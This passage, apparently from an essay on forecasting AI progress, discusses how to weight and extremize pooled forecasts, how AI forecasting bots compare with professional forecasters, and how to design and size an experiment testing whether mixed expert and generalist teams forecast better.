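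With more data, weighting can be part of a successful system. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that combines people's forecasts with those of statistical models. It weights each source by its assessed skill, gives more weight to forecasts made closer to the date the answer is known, and corrects for overconfidence. SAGE handled 398 questions in eight months, far more than the XPT's 38 resolved questions, but its developers still reported having too few resolved questions in the early months.

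Past accuracy helps even less with long-run risks. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their forecasts of various risks by 2100, so giving the more accurate forecasters more weight would have had little systematic effect on the combined forecast.

Weighting people by how well they predicted others' forecasts would have had a large effect on the combined forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found a median probability of AI-caused extinction of 0.088% among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, compared with 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. Those two figures average 0.16%, about a tenth of the 1.69% average for the full groups, but nobody knows which average is more accurate.

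### Pushing the forecast away from 50%

Averaging can waste separate evidence. If an expert and a generalist each reach 80% for unrelated reasons, their average is still 80%, even though their combined evidence supports a higher probability. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined forecast further from 50%. The organizer converts the average probability into odds, raises the odds to a power greater than 1, and converts the result back into a probability.

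If the two started from even odds and each has separate evidence worth odds of 4 to 1, their combined evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Raising the odds of their average forecast to the power of 2 gives the same result. If they had both relied on the same article, their average of 80% would already be correct and the power should be 1.

The right power therefore depends on who is in the pool. A pool of experts and generalists who share little evidence should get a higher power than a pool of ten researchers who have read the same papers. A study that applied the same mild adjustment to both pools could underestimate the benefit of mixing, because the adjustment would not fully account for the mixed pool's extra evidence.

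Extremizing enlarges a group's shared error when its average is on the wrong side of 50%, which is a risk for groups that tend to underestimate AI progress. The experts' and superforecasters' average was below 50% on all four AI outcomes. With a power of 1.5, chosen for illustration, their 5.45% forecast for an Olympiad gold medal would have fallen to about 1.4%. Across the four outcomes, the mixed pool's average log penalty would have risen from 1.94 to 2.73, which is worse than the superforecasters' 2.60.

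### AI systems in the pool

An organizer can also add software to the pool. In early 2026, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters, all generalists with strong records on the site, with ten of the best forecasting bots on 99 questions about business, politics, AI and other subjects. The head-to-head score for each question was 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professional team's. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), so the professionals' small lead could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03, equivalent to giving about 18% less probability to the actual outcomes than the professionals did.

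The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This hints that people and bots make different mistakes, so pooling their forecasts might beat using either alone. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2 against the professionals, better than the best single bot's −4.51, but larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined. Quality and variety seem to matter more than team size, although the differences among the small teams could be due to chance.

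Several AI models had roughly caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench by July 2026, but this result is harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI, some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, while software generates others from databases such as Yahoo! Finance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), written before that result, objects that the benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasts from a single round in 2024, on different questions. It also argues that AI has an advantage on questions with plenty of data. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasts, but it recommends using superforecasters together with AI.

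Benjamin and colleagues tested combining human forecasters with statistical models in a randomized trial with 1,085 users. Some participants saw only historical data, while others also saw the models' forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the models' forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only the data, and including the models in the combined forecast also helped. The models were mostly simple methods that extrapolate a series of numbers, and only about 45% of the questions had a suitable series. The trial is therefore better evidence for adding a trend forecast than for adding a modern language model.

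Whether software adds more than a second human group depends on how similar its errors are to the first group's. If two forecasts are equally accurate and unbiased, averaging them cuts the expected squared error by 5% when their errors correlate at 0.9 and by 25% when they correlate at 0.5. Nobody seems to have published these correlations for experts, generalists, AI systems and trend lines on AI questions.

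A language model may forecast much like a generalist. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells the model that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. A bot that follows this advice may underestimate AI progress, as the superforecasters did. A trend line assumes that growth will continue, so its errors are more likely to differ from the superforecasters' errors. Since the XPT's medians didn't beat trend extrapolation, an organizer with one good human group might gain more from adding a trend forecast than from recruiting a second group.

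### A fair test of mixed teams

Researchers can randomize whom an expert works with, though not who is an expert. They could recruit experts and generalists, then randomly assign the experts to all-expert or mixed teams and the generalists to all-generalist or mixed teams. With ten teams of each kind and ten people per team, this would take 150 experts and 150 generalists. LEAP has enough experts for this, but the XPT's 32 AI experts would have filled only two expert teams and two mixed ones. The experiment needs several teams of each kind because one persuasive person can sway a whole team.

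Another 50 experts and 50 generalists would forecast alone. The researchers could repeatedly draw pools of ten forecasts from this group, all from experts, all from generalists, or five from each. Comparing these pools would show the effect of composition by itself, and comparing the mixed pools with the mixed teams would show what discussion adds.

Effort has to be equal too. Superforecasters spent about twice as long as experts on LEAP's surveys, so an ordinary comparison would partly measure time spent. The researchers could pay everyone for the same number of hours and close the questions when that time is up. They would also need to keep experts from dropping out, since a mixed team that loses its experts becomes a team of generalists.

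Researchers should combine every team's forecasts with the same formula, chosen before any answers are known. A plain median is a reasonable choice for the main result. A second analysis could adjust the weights and the amount of extremizing separately for each kind of team, using only practice questions. If mixed teams win under the plain median but lose under the adjusted formula, the method of combining matters more than the composition.

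Before each question opens, someone outside the teams should write down a trend forecast and the period it is based on, so that nobody can choose a flattering trend afterward. For yes-or-no questions, that person can derive a probability from the size of past deviations from the trend. The questions should also include developments that experts might expect too soon, such as the use of AI in hospitals. Otherwise the most optimistic teams could win simply because progress was fast.

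### How many questions the test needs

The number of questions needed depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect and how much the results vary. For illustration, suppose they want to detect a difference of 0.02 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale between mixed teams and one kind of uniform team. Suppose also that both kinds of team answer every question, and that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.10 across questions. That is about what to expect if their forecasts usually differ by around 10 percentage points on questions near even odds.

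For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent questions is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10² / 0.02² = 196

Questions about AI are rarely independent, so the researchers need the same correction that made the XPT's four AI outcomes count as fewer than two independent ones. If questions come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the researchers must multiply the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For clusters of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, so the experiment needs 1,078 questions.

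| Questions per cluster | Questions needed | Clusters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 2 | 294 | 147 |
| 5 | 588 | 118 |
| 10 | 1,078 | 108 |

Asking ten questions about each development instead of two adds 784 questions but reduces the number of separate developments needed only from 147 to 108. The researchers would do better to ask one or two questions each about many different subjects, such as chip exports, court rulings, company revenue, drug trials and robot deliveries.

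Smaller differences would be much harder to detect. With the same standard deviation, it would take 1,600 independent questions to detect a difference of 0.007, the most that simple averaging could have gained on the XPT's four AI outcomes. In the comparison between professionals and bots, the confidence interval implies that the difference between the teams varied by about 18 points from question to question, so reliably detecting a true difference of 1.25 points would have taken about 1,650 independent questions instead of 99.

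At the professionals' pace of 99 questions in a season of about 14 weeks, a team could answer 196 questions in two seasons but would need eleven seasons to answer 1,078. The ten teams of each kind could instead divide the questions, about 108 each. The researchers would then have to account for differences in skill between teams, which the calculation above leaves out. They would also need a larger sample to show that mixed teams beat both kinds of uniform team, because both comparisons would have to succeed.

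Results from even a thousand questions can be misleading if the questions all close in the same year, because an unexpected jump in AI capabilities could affect most of them at once. They would then behave statistically like one large cluster. Spreading the questions over several years would make the experiment slower, but it could reveal errors both by forecasters who expect rapid progress and by those who expect little change.
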